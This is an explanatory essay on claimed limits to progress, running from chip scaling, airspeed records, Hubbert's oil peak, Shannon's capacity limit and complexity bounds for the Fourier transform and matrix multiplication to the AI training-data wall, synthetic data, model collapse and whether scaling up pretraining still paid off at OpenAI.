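Transistors kept shrinking. Intel's 2004 chip had about 1.1 million transistors per square millimetre, and Nvidia's 2022 H100 had nearly 100 million. Designers used the extra transistors to add more processors running side by side at modest speeds. A claim in 2004 that chips had hit a wall was therefore right about clock speed but wrong about total calculations per second, at least for work that programmers can split into parallel pieces. Programs that must do one step after another have gained far less.

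### The airspeed record

Aircraft had a similar run of replacements, and then it stopped. Astral Codex Ten describes the airspeed record as three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it neared its own limit and gave way to the next, from propellers to jets. The last generation topped out near 3,500 km/h. The record for a crewed jet, 3,530 km/h, belongs to the American SR-71 spy plane and dates from 1976. (The post calls the last engines ramjets, which compress air by the speed of the aircraft alone. The SR-71 had turbojets that worked partly as ramjets at top speed.)

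A faster aircraft is physically possible. The X-15, a rocket plane released from a bomber, reached about 7,270 km/h in 1967, and in 2004 NASA's uncrewed X-43A flew under its own air-breathing engine at nearly ten times the speed of sound. But for fifty years, faster aircraft have lacked a customer. The SR-71 was built to photograph other countries, and satellites could do much of that without risking a pilot. Airlines found that passengers would not pay enough to cover the fuel even for Concorde, which flew at about 2,200 km/h. The blog post sensibly argues that predicting this plateau would have required both an engineer to calculate what the engine could do and an economist to see that no country would fund the next one.

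In both chipmaking and aviation, experts made good estimates of what the current method could reach. The chip industry then developed new methods that went further because chips with smaller transistors had millions of buyers, while aviation did not because there was no market for a faster spy plane.

### American oil

In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, predicted when American oil production would peak. On a graph of yearly production, the area under the whole curve equals all the oil the country will ever produce, so an estimate of that total, combined with past production, limits the shape of the rest of the curve. Hubbert assumed a roughly bell-shaped curve and tried two totals. With 150 billion barrels the peak came around 1965, and with 200 billion around 1970. A third more oil delayed the peak by only about five years because a bigger total also lets production climb higher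 before it falls.

US oil production peaked in 1970 at about 9.6 million barrels a day and fell to about 5 million by 2008. The peak was some 17% above Hubbert's curve, but he got the date right, and for nearly four decades his resource limit described what happened better than his many critics had. Then drillers combined horizontal wells with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock with high-pressure fluid, and started getting oil out of shale that had not been worth drilling. Production passed the 1970 peak in 2018 and has since gone above 13 million barrels a day.

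Hubbert had estimated how much oil companies could recover with the methods and prices he thought likely, and the ground held much more. His resource limit therefore depended partly on the methods available. Scarcity pushed oil above $100 a barrel in 2008 and again from 2011 to 2014, and those prices attracted the money needed to develop the new method for extracting shale oil. High prices don't always lead to a way around scarcity, and shale wells run down quickly, so American production will peak again.

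The same reasoning failed much sooner when applied to the whole world. Hubbert expected world production to peak around 2000 at about 12.5 billion barrels a year. Producers pumped more than twice that in 2000, and output has grown since. He knew the American fields well, but his estimate of the total oil in the rest of the world was much more of a guess.

### The telephone line

The mathematician Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that a noisy channel has a maximum rate at which anyone can send information through it with as few errors as they like. For the standard kind of random noise, the rate is

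C = B·log2(1 + S/N)

where C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the bandwidth (the width of the band of frequencies the channel carries, in hertz) and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. The theorem covers every coding scheme that anyone will ever invent.

An ordinary telephone call carries frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 Hz, so the bandwidth B is 3,100 Hz. Suppose the line has a signal-to-noise ratio of 35 decibels. Decibels are logarithmic, so S/N = 10^(35/10) = 10^3.5, or about 3,162. Then log2(1 + S/N) is about 11.63, and multiplying by B gives roughly 36,000 bits per second.

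Modems, which sent computer data as sound over telephone lines, gradually approached this figure. They ran at 9.6 kbit/s in the mid-1980s, 14.4 in 1991, 28.8 in 1994 and 33.6 in 1996, which is 93% of the capacity just calculated. After that, a better code could add almost nothing. More power would not help much either, because capacity grows only logarithmically with power. Doubling S/N adds about 3 kbit/s, and doubling the capacity to 72 kbit/s would take a signal more than 3,000 times as strong.

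The 56 kbit/s modems of the late 1990s raised Shannon's limit, rather than violating it, by reducing the noise. By then the middle of the telephone network was digital, and on a good line much of the noise came from the exchange rounding the signal to a fixed set of levels. An internet provider with a digital connection to the network could avoid that rounding when sending data to customers, which increased S/N and therefore the limit. The rounding remained in the other direction, and customers uploaded at 33.6 kbit/s.

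Broadband increased the bandwidth, which matters far more than the signal-to-noise ratio because it multiplies the whole expression. The 3,100 Hz limit came from filters in the telephone network. The copper wire to the house can carry frequencies up to about a million hertz over a few kilometres, although high frequencies fade faster. With B = 1,000,000 and a worse signal-to-noise ratio of 25 decibels, the formula gives about 8.3 million bits per second, some 230 times the old capacity. Early broadband over telephone wire offered up to about 8 million. Telephone companies paid for new equipment at both ends of the line because households wanted the speed. Anyone who said in 1990 that a voice call could never carry more than 36 kbit/s under these conditions was correct, but that limit did not apply to the wire itself.

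### Two guessed floors in mathematics

A theorem can also establish the smallest number of steps that any method needs to do a calculation. Until the autumn of 2026, researchers had firm beliefs about this minimum, but no general proof, for two of the most common calculations in computing.

The Fourier transform takes N samples of a signal, such as a recorded sound, and works out how strongly each of N frequencies is present. The obvious method takes about N² steps. The fast Fourier transform, which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, takes about N log N. For a million samples, it needs about 20 million steps instead of a trillion. Nobody substantially improved on N log N for sixty years, and researchers widely believed it was the best possible.

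They also had a proof that seemed to support them. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern showed that computing the Fourier transform of n inputs takes at least ½·n·log2 n steps if each step adds two earlier values after multiplying them by constants no larger than 1 in size. *An Omega((n log n)/R) Lower Bound for Fourier Transform Computation* (2014) retells the short argument. Each value computed so far is written as a row of numbers, one for each input, and the proof bounds the largest determinant of any square block of those rows. This starts at 1, and a new row that combines two old ones with constants of at most 1 can at most double it. The determinant of the Fourier transform is n^(n/2) in size, so reaching it takes at least log2(n^(n/2)) = ½·n·log2 n steps.

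The proof is sound, but its bound no longer holds if the constants can be large, because one step can then multiply the determinant by a thousand or a million. Later proofs of N log N also came with restrictions, according to Maier (2026) in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*. Without those restrictions, nobody could show that the Fourier transform needs noticeably more than N steps.

In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written algorithm that slightly beat N log N. Others enlarged the saving, and *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound* (Yao and Liu, 2026) reached N·(log N)^(1−0.00302), with a proof in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. For a million samples, that is about 0.9% less than N log N. On 24 November OpenAI settled the exponent for linear circuits, the standard model, in which each step forms a weighted sum of two earlier values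 with any constants as weights. The cost grows as N·(log N)^(1/2), apart from a possible extra factor that grows more slowly than any power of log N. Lean has checked both the faster algorithm and the proof that no algorithm in this model can achieve a smaller exponent.

For a million samples, Maier calculates that taking the square root cuts the logarithmic factor from roughly 20 to 4.5, so the speed-up is at most four or five times, before overheads. The new algorithm must also use constants larger than 1 to beat Morgenstern's bound, and large constants can magnify rounding errors. Phones and MRI scanners will therefore keep using the 1965 method.

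Whole-number multiplication is a similar case. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven had found a way to multiply two n-digit numbers in about n log n steps, and most people in the field thought no method could do better. In October, an OpenAI algorithm did it in slightly fewer. Harvey (2026) remarks in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* that most of the other surprising results OpenAI released had at least been expected to be true, but this one had not.

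By contrast, researchers found faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the school method takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen cut each matrix into four blocks and found a way to multiply them with seven block multiplications instead of the usual eight. Repeating this inside each block lowers the exponent from 3 to log₂ 7, or about 2.807. The smallest exponent any method can reach, called ω, cannot be below 2 because the answer has n² entries.

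Later methods brought the exponent down to about 2.376 by 1990, but then progress nearly stopped, and the best figure at the start of 2026 was 2.371. An improvement in 2021 was so small that Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) called it the end of the line for the method researchers had relied on for decades. The goal was an exponent of 2. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) recalls that colleagues over the years expressed "extreme confidence" that the exponent was 2, and that he was sceptical only because he saw no strong argument for it.

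OpenAI's model proved in the autumn that the matrix multiplication exponent, ω, is at most 9/4, or 2.25, using an argument that started from multiplying polynomials. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, then built an explicit algorithm that reaches the same exponent. Three other mathematicians showed that 9/4 was the best this type of argument could give, but this limit applied only to the method and left open whether a different idea could get closer to 2. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof, with the exponent checked in Lean, that ω is exactly 9/4, so no method can get closer.

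Maier (2026) outlines the proof in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The proof assumes an algorithm that beats 9/4 and shows that it could be used to compress a certain kind of network of small calculations repeatedly, until the network needed less computation than a separate theorem allows, so the algorithm cannot exist. For grids with 10,000 rows, the competing exponents would mean the following, ignoring constant factors.

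| Exponent | Origin | Multiplications for n = 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | School method | 1 trillion |
| 2.807 | Strassen, 1969 | 170 billion |
| 2.371 | Best known before autumn 2026 | 3 billion |
| 2.25 | Proved exact value | 1 billion |
| 2 | Widely expected value | 100 million |

The constant factors are enormous for every method with a lower exponent than Strassen's. Pass calls his algorithm "galactic", meaning that it would be useful only on inputs far too big to exist. The theorem also applies only to exact arithmetic, and it does not cover matrices with special structure or calculations that can tolerate an approximate answer.

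Both guesses came from long experience, and both were wrong, in opposite directions. The guessed floor for the Fourier transform was too high because people mistook sixty years without progress, and proofs that held only under certain conditions, for a general limit. The guessed floor for matrix multiplication was too low. The exponent had stalled at 2.37 and people expected it to keep falling to 2, but the real floor turned out to be not far below 2.37. In both cases, the plateau was a poor guide to how much improvement remained.

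### A test for a claimed limit

These cases suggest four questions to put to anyone who announces a limit.

A predicted ceiling may be based on a theorem, a limited resource, the workings of one technique, or the shape of a chart, and these deserve very different amounts of trust. One based on a chart gives little reason to expect progress to slow at any particular time.

A limit matters in practice when current technology is close to it. In 1996 modems were at 93% of Shannon's limit, so it constrained what engineers could do next. The 9/4 bound rules out any general method with a lower exponent, but practical programs are so far above it that it will not constrain them.

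A predicted ceiling can break when one of its assumptions changes. Proofs of limits list their assumptions, but forecasts often leave them unstated. Hubbert's estimate of total recoverable oil rested on an unstated assumption about the price of oil, and the IEA's forecast of flat annual solar installations rested on one about the cost of panels.

A limit that costs rich customers money every day is much more likely to fall than one that costs nobody anything. Chipmakers paid for extreme ultraviolet light, but nobody paid for a successor to the SR-71.

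The IEA is again forecasting a plateau in annual solar installations, and on a chart the forecast looks like its earlier mistaken ones. It expects the world to add 547 GW in 2026, down 14% from 2025 and the first fall in more than a decade. Øvrebø reports that the agency expects only 632 GW in 2030, almost the same as in 2025. It forecasts a total of 3.6 TW over 2026–2031, or about 600 GW a year (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*).

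This time, though, the forecast rests on an identifiable cause. China, which installed more than 60% of the world's new solar capacity in 2025, has stopped paying developers fixed prices and now makes them sell their power on the market. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) reports that the research firm BloombergNEF also expects a fall, with Chinese installations dropping from 383 GW in 2025 to 243 GW in 2026. Solar farms in several large markets also produce so much at midday that grid operators switch some of them off and the power sells for very little. Installations are already falling, so solar has reached this limit.

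The forecast of a fall in 2026 is therefore well founded. The level in 2030 depends on whether midday power stays nearly worthless. That could change if batteries become cheap enough to store it for the evening, grids expand, or new industries set up where power is cheap. Anyone who can buy electricity for almost nothing at noon and sell it after dark has a reason to buy batteries.

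## Has AI run out of training data?

The best-known forecast of a data shortage in AI resembles Hubbert's forecast for American oil. The AI forecast combines an estimate of how much text people have written with a record of how fast developers' use of it has grown. Many people have taken it as support for the data wall, the claim that AI progress will stall when useful human-written text runs out.

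In November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI published *Will we run out of ML data?* They expected developers to exhaust high-quality English text before 2026. They projected demand in two ways, and both gave a median date in 2024. "High-quality" meant the mixture that developers then preferred, roughly half web pages and half edited work such as books and scientific papers. They expected lower-quality text to last until some time between 2030 and 2050.

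The forecast that good text would run out within about three years assumed that trends would continue and that nobody would find ways to learn more from less text. The forecasters themselves called these assumptions unrealistic. Text had never been scarce, so nobody had tried very hard to use it sparingly, and they expected easy gains, including ways to pick good text out of poor sources. When they polled Epoch's staff, the average answer was a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

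### From 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues redid their estimate in 2024. *Will we run out of data?* put the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It projected that a single training run would use all of it between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% interval), with a median of 2028.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Google's index contains 250 billion web pages. They used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to estimate that an average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text. A token takes up about 4 bytes, so the indexed pages would hold about 440 trillion tokens. When they let each figure vary over its plausible range, the median was 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of the uncertainty comes from the page count, which could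 be from 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

Most of this text is not worth training on. Epoch's team judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of it after removing duplicates, based on experiments in which researchers discarded more and more of a web dataset until the model stopped improving. But developers can also train a model on the same text several times. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a scaling law to repeated passes and estimated that repetition could be worth between 3 and 15 times as much text. Epoch's team cut the upper figure to 5, because reaching 15 would take a very large number of wasteful passes. For example, if 20% of the text is usable and repetition triples its value, 510 trillion tokens yield 102 trillion usable tokens, which are worth 306 trillion after repetition.

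The 2022 estimate was about 10 trillion. The team attributes a fivefold increase to the discovery that carefully filtered web pages can train a better model than edited collections can. Training on the same text repeatedly added a further factor of 2 to 5. Together these raise the estimate to between 100 and 250 trillion, most of the way to the new figure. Researchers had found a use for text they had previously written off, as drillers did with shale, and almost none of the increase came from people writing more.

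Epoch's 2022 forecast was more accurate about demand for data than about supply. By mid-2024 the largest datasets held around 10 trillion tokens, and Meta had used 15 trillion for Llama 3. Developers reached 10 trillion roughly when Epoch had predicted, and there was still plenty of text left to use.

### How much a tenfold error matters

Villalobos and colleagues found that the largest training datasets had been growing by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, which is a factor of 10^0.38, or 2.4. If the largest dataset now has D tokens and the stock is S, the number of years until one run uses the whole stock is

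t = log10(S / D) / 0.38

A tenfold error in S changes log10(S) by 1, so it shifts the date by 1/0.38, or about 2.6 years. The table starts from 10 trillion tokens in mid-2024 and ignores growth in the stock.

| Usable stock (tokens) | Years until one run uses it all | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 trillion | 0 | mid-2024 |
| 100 trillion | 2.6 | early 2027 |
| 300 trillion | 3.9 | mid-2028 |
| 1,000 trillion | 5.3 | late 2029 |
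| 3,000 trillion | 6.5 | early 2031 |

Epoch's revision fits the formula closely. Its estimate of the data stock rose thirtyfold, which implies a delay of 3.9 years, and its median date for running out moved from 2024 to 2028.

Large errors in the estimated stock matter little because demand multiplies every year while the stock hardly changes. A third more text would delay exhaustion by only four months, and losing access to half the web because website owners blocked AI companies would bring it forward by less than ten. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed social platforms and messaging apps could bring the total raw stock to about 3,000 trillion tokens. Using it all would delay exhaustion by about a year and a half, but would be a grave violation of privacy. They also calculated that ten million people typing new text at 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce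 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. By the formula, that text would delay exhaustion by less than a year even if every word were good enough to use three times.

The date is much more sensitive to demand. If datasets grew by 0.19 orders of magnitude a year, half the historical rate, a stock of 300 trillion tokens would last almost eight years instead of four. Demand could also grow faster. Developers often "overtrain" smaller models, giving them more text than is ideal for the compute spent, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Epoch's team calculated that fivefold overtraining would bring the date forward to 2027 and hundredfold overtraining to 2025.

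So the forecast can survive a bad estimate of how much text exists, but not a change of plan by a few companies. In 2025 OpenAI did change its plan: GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, according to Epoch estimates reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

### "Peak data"

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that AI had reached peak data. Compute was still growing, he said, but data was not, because "we have but one internet". Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* reports that he compared data to fossil fuel and said that pretraining as people knew it would "unquestionably end". He said agents and synthetic data (text written by models) would be among the things that came next.

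Sutskever was right that the internet grows slowly. Epoch's team estimated that indexed text grows by 0% to 10% a year, while the largest training datasets grow by 140%. But the comparison with fuel is misleading, because burning oil destroys it, while developers can train every new model on the same text. A fixed stock stops them from using 2.4 times as much text each year, but it doesn't reduce the amount they already use.

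In the two years since, pretraining has continued to improve, and Cotra and Denain date the sharp acceleration at OpenAI to February 2026. Their figures come from text in OpenAI's codebase, so they are weaker evidence about ordinary prose. Anthropic's loss has also kept falling, as Kaplan disclosed in December 2026. Yann Dubois, who co-leads an OpenAI team that handles the later stages of training, thought around 2024 that pretraining was starting to hit a wall. According to The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, he said of the data wall after the release of GPT-5.5 in 2026 that "it seems we haven't quite hit it yet". He added that companies had found different ways around the scarcity of data, but would not describe OpenAI's.

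### Better text

Some of the ways around the data limit are public. Dubois describes "mid-training", a stage between pretraining and later training in which developers give extra weight to the text they think most useful. After pretraining on all kinds of text, including forum chatter and advertisements, they train the model more heavily on sources such as Wikipedia and GitHub, where programmers share code.

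Villalobos and colleagues expected only modest gains from choosing text more carefully, citing one experiment in which pruning a dataset helped less than tripling its size would have. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found much larger gains. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model, from GPT-2 to the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, and a public text collection. The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection draws on scrapes of the whole web and uses a classifier trained to predict which text will improve a model.

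They then trained models on combinations of the recipes and the collections at several levels of compute. Because the models had learned from different text, their losses could not be compared, so they were tested on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At the highest level of compute, 10^19 operations, the 2025 data cut the compute needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so a better collection helped an old recipe about as much as it helped a new one.

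The largest compute budget was ten million times smaller than the 10^26 operations that leading models approach. Patel and Han give reasons why data might matter less at that scale. A small model has limited capacity, so its developers must choose its training data carefully, while a large model may do better with a larger, lower-quality collection. Aggressive filtering also leaves so little text that a large model would have to train on it dozens of times, which works worse than training on more text of lower quality. And many improvements in training recipes were meant to keep training from breaking down as developers use more compute, not to save compute, so an experiment on small models doesn't measure that benefit.

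The experiment also cannot show what happens when text runs short. By the usual rule for balancing model size against data, a run of 10^19 operations calls for about 6 billion tokens, fewer than the 2019 collection held. So Patel and Han were measuring the benefit of better text when there is enough of it. They say they did not investigate whether synthetic text can enlarge a collection without harming the model. If it cannot, they think the main source of pretraining progress will stall, because "you can only curate a fixed set of data by so much". They say they have no particular reason to expect this.

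### Text for sale

Developers also started paying for text. By mid-2024 they were signing deals with Reddit and news publishers (O'Brien, 2024, *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out*). In July 2026, 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* reported that AI companies were buying second-hand books in orders of 1,000 to a million copies, and that some booksellers' sales had risen fivefold within months. Lorica (2026), in *Something changed in how AI gets fed*, describes the web becoming a market in which publishers set conditions on what AI products may read.

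The highest prices are for text that experts write or check. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026) reports that Snorkel AI, which used to sell labelling tools and now sells finished datasets, reached a valuation above $3.5 billion after its revenue rose eighteenfold in a year. Specialists first set the standards, then software rules produce large amounts of data from a small number of real examples, and models add some more under supervision. In one project with the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre in New York, experts wrote eight rules for classifying patient records and hand-labelled 3,200 records to check the rules.

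Scarcity is also uneven across languages. Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028. If the same share holds for tokens, the indexed web contains between 6 and 7 trillion tokens of Chinese before any filtering, less than half of what Llama 3 was trained on. Chinese developers also train on other languages. Alibaba, for example, trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages. But English text only partly makes up for the shortage of material in Chinese and about Chinese subjects.

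### Text written by models

A model can write any amount of text, so there would be no shortage if synthetic text were as good as human text. The best-known objection is model collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that models get steadily worse if each learns only from the previous model's output. Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto told O'Brien that this is like photocopying a photocopy.

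*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes the simplest case, in which a bell curve is repeatedly fitted to samples drawn from the previous one. With 100 samples in each round, the standard fitted variance is on average 1% too small, because the samples lie closer to their own average than to the true one. The expected variance falls to 37% of the original after 100 rounds and below 1% after 500, so the curve shrinks towards a single point. In language, rare facts and unusual phrasings disappear first. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes the collapse to each round losing some information about the real text, with nothing to restore it.

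The main reply is that models need not train only on synthetic text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the original human text and added each round of synthetic text to it, and the models no longer collapsed. In the simple statistical model they analysed, the error after n rounds is proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², which never exceeds 1.65 times the error of the first round. If each round of data replaces the last, the error grows in proportion to n, without limit.

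Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, however, proved in another model that collapse persists even when real and synthetic text are mixed. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that even a small share of synthetic data can cause it, and that keeping a high enough share of real data is critical to stability. Part of the disagreement is over the term "model collapse", which Gerstgrasser and colleagues warn that researchers use in different senses. In their analysis the error stays bounded over many generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues are concerned with whether adding more data keeps improving a single model. They can both be right, but the second question matters more for the data wall, because a mixture can be stable without helping to replace human text.

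All these models assume that synthetic text is a random sample of what the previous model would write, but developers avoid working that way. They commonly have a model rewrite real documents in other styles, so that each sentence is still based on something a person wrote. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), text that models wrote from scratch did worse as training data than text from every rewriting method tested. The same paper summarises an experiment with more than 1,000 models, in which models learned substantially faster from a mixture containing about 30% synthetic text. Faster learning saves compute, but it does not by itself show that a model would end up better than one trained on enough real text.

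Another method is to generate material that a computer can check. For example, a model can write a fix for a bug in a program, and the program's existing tests show whether the fix works. The test result is information that the model did not supply, so the photocopying argument does not apply. According to *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, this method has become central to the later stages of training and has recently started to be used in pretraining. It works much better for code and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, than for history or medicine.

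*It's All Training* (2026), by researchers at the French company Pleias and several universities, tested an extreme form of rewriting. The researchers had models turn 58,698 Wikipedia articles and a few thousand other pages, about 80 million tokens in total, into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers. They trained one model with 600 million parameters on this text and an identical one on the original English Wikipedia, which it read about 17 times over. The model trained on rewritten text scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests, which suggests that models learn more from rewritten versions of a fixed stock of text than from rereading it. It trailed Alibaba's Qwen3 of the same size by only 4.7 points on these tests, after training on a small fraction of the tokens. It did considerably worse on questions that rewarded broad knowledge of the web, since most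 of the web was not in its sources. The models that did the rewriting had themselves learned from web text, so the experiment does not show that AI training can do without it.

Developers cannot control the synthetic text that other people put online. O'Brien quotes Selena Deckelmann of the Wikimedia Foundation on the spread of automatically generated "garbage content". Nobody can reliably tell such text from human writing. Old archives are unaffected, but new web pages become less useful to developers each year.

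### How much text the largest models use

The leading American laboratories do not publish the size of their datasets, but several makers of open-weight models do. Meta reported 15.6 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout in April 2025. Zhipu AI reported 28.5 trillion for GLM-5 in February 2026. Epoch's growth rate, starting from Llama 3.1, would have given about 62 trillion by then. The disclosed figures have therefore roughly doubled since 2024, which is slower than Epoch's trend.

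For the closed models, Villalobos and colleagues supply a formula that converts training compute C into tokens:

D = √(20C / 6)

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token, and the 20 is the number of tokens per parameter that makes the best use of a given amount of compute. Overtraining by a factor of k multiplies the result by √k.

| Training compute | Ideal balance | Overtrained 10× | Overtrained 100× |
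| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^26 | 18 trillion | 58 trillion | 183 trillion |
| 10^27 | 58 trillion | 183 trillion | 577 trillion |
| 5 × 10^28 | 408 trillion | 1,291 trillion | 4,082 trillion |

The first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Anthropic's chief architect has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer. So the top row is a fair guide to many current models, though the real figures may be lower because part of the compute goes to reinforcement learning. The rule was fitted to older designs that use every parameter on every token. But newer designs use only some of their parameters on each token, so they process more text with the same compute, which moves them towards the right of the table. Even 183 trillion tokens is below Epoch's central estimate of the stock, though above the bottom of its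 range. All these figures count repeated and synthetic tokens, so the amount of distinct human text is smaller.

Patel and Han write that frontier models are up to 100 times overtrained because developers want to save compute when running them. That is hard to reconcile with a binding shortage of text, because a laboratory short of text would train a larger model on the text it had. Developers still use extra tokens to save compute, which implies that compute is scarcer than text.

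The supply of human-written text is a resource limit because it is finite and grows slowly, but its size depends on what researchers know how to use. The date when it runs out is only an extrapolated limit. The limited supply has not stopped the largest models so far, but it has made certain kinds of text expensive, particularly expert work and material in languages other than English, and companies now spend heavily on both. The 2022 forecast failed. The 2024 forecast has not yet been tested, because its range of dates has only just begun and its median is more than a year away.

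If the stock of text does run out, developers can keep enlarging models without adding text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could bring gains equal to about a hundredfold increase in compute under normal scaling before progress levelled off. O'Brien reports from Epoch's work that compute is growing fourfold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years, although developers would need more compute than usual to get the same gain. Epoch's team also expected that by then investment in synthetic data, other kinds of data and more efficient learning would have overcome the shortage.

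## Did pretraining stop paying off?

Developers could have plenty of text left and still find that another round of pretraining was not worth its cost. Several well-placed people said in late 2024 that pretraining had already reached this point. Outsiders could not check the claim because the laboratories kept their loss figures secret. OpenAI published its figures on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic followed on 4 December.

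### The walls of 2022 and 2024

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine *Nautilus*. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, produces all of today's large language models. Marcus argued that scaling laws are observed regularities, unlike the law of gravity, and might stop holding. He also thought loss was the wrong measure, since a model could get better at predicting words without understanding them. He cited results from DeepMind and others in which making models larger than GPT-3 had done little to improve truthfulness, reasoning or common sense. He wrote that the field might already be near diminishing returns and that researchers should combine neural networks with systems that follow explicit rules.

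Marcus was right that a scaling law is only a fitted curve, but he had no particular reason to expect the curve to fail soon. A year later OpenAI released GPT-4, which passed a simulated bar exam that GPT-3.5 had failed. No model then beat GPT-4's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for roughly a year, according to Epoch AI, and no later model has led for a third as long.

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of Google's expectations, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus had beaten its predecessor by less than its size and cost seemed to warrant. The same week Ilya Sutskever, who had been one of the strongest believers in scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued.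 He said researchers were back in an "age of wonder and discovery", looking for the next thing to scale. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X that "there is no wall".

These reports deserved more weight than Marcus's essay because they came from people who had seen the runs. The companies had also spent more and got less than they expected, which is what a limit of the method would look like from inside.

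### A flat stretch at OpenAI

OpenAI tested 13 base models (models that have finished pretraining but no later stage) on a fixed set of code from its own codebase, which it had held out of their training. Cotra and Denain plotted the log-perplexities against release dates, leaving out an unreleased OpenAI model, and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Log-perplexity falls by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year after it. The second rate is about seven times the first, but the ratio ranges from about four to ten depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

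Small differences in loss matter because loss is an average per token, so they add up over a long text. GPT-4o's loss on this code is about 0.904 and GPT-4.5's is about 0.876. Over a file of 1,000 tokens, the gap of 0.028 adds up to 28, so GPT-4.5 gives the correct file a probability e^28 times as high, which is more than a trillion times. When loss falls by 0.022 a year, perplexity falls by about 2% a year, and when loss falls by 0.156 a year, perplexity falls by about 14%.

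Sutskever's remark holds up well for OpenAI, his former company. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, have similar losses. The blog concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two came from later training and the move to reasoning models. The one exception was GPT-4.5, code-named Orion. Since GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 nearly match, the chart's gentle downward slope before 2026 probably comes largely from GPT-3.5, the weakest model, at the far left.

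OpenAI may still have improved its pretraining in those years, even though the loss stayed flat. The chart plots loss against time, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training compute instead. A company that learns to reach the same loss with less compute has improved its pretraining, but a chart of loss against time doesn't show this. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 at launch, and $5 for GPT-4o fourteen months later. Prices can differ from costs, but a sixfold cut suggests that much of OpenAI's progress went into making models cheaper.

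GPT-4.5 is the best test of whether more scale still worked, because OpenAI did build it much larger. Its loss fell, as the scaling law predicts. The scores below are on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Both the scores and the losses come from oaoage.

| Model | Released | Loss of the base model | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
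| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 gained 10 points over GPT-4o, so the larger run made a better model. But o1 had gained more than that two months earlier without any fall in loss. OpenAI charged 30 times as much for GPT-4.5's input as for GPT-4o's, and 15 times as much for its output. It launched o3 at four times GPT-4o's price for both, though o3 writes far more tokens per answer. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025. Pretraining had stopped paying off commercially because another dollar bought more improvement elsewhere, but the scaling law still held.

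### How a model improves at the same loss

OpenAI does not say exactly how its models derive from one another. AI Futures Project's best guess, in *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, is that the company trained base models such as GPT-4o to reason, using reinforcement learning on computer-graded problems and further training on high-quality examples. The identical losses of GPT-4o and o1 fit that account. The table lists a reasoning model's loss as that of its base model, so later training does not change the number.

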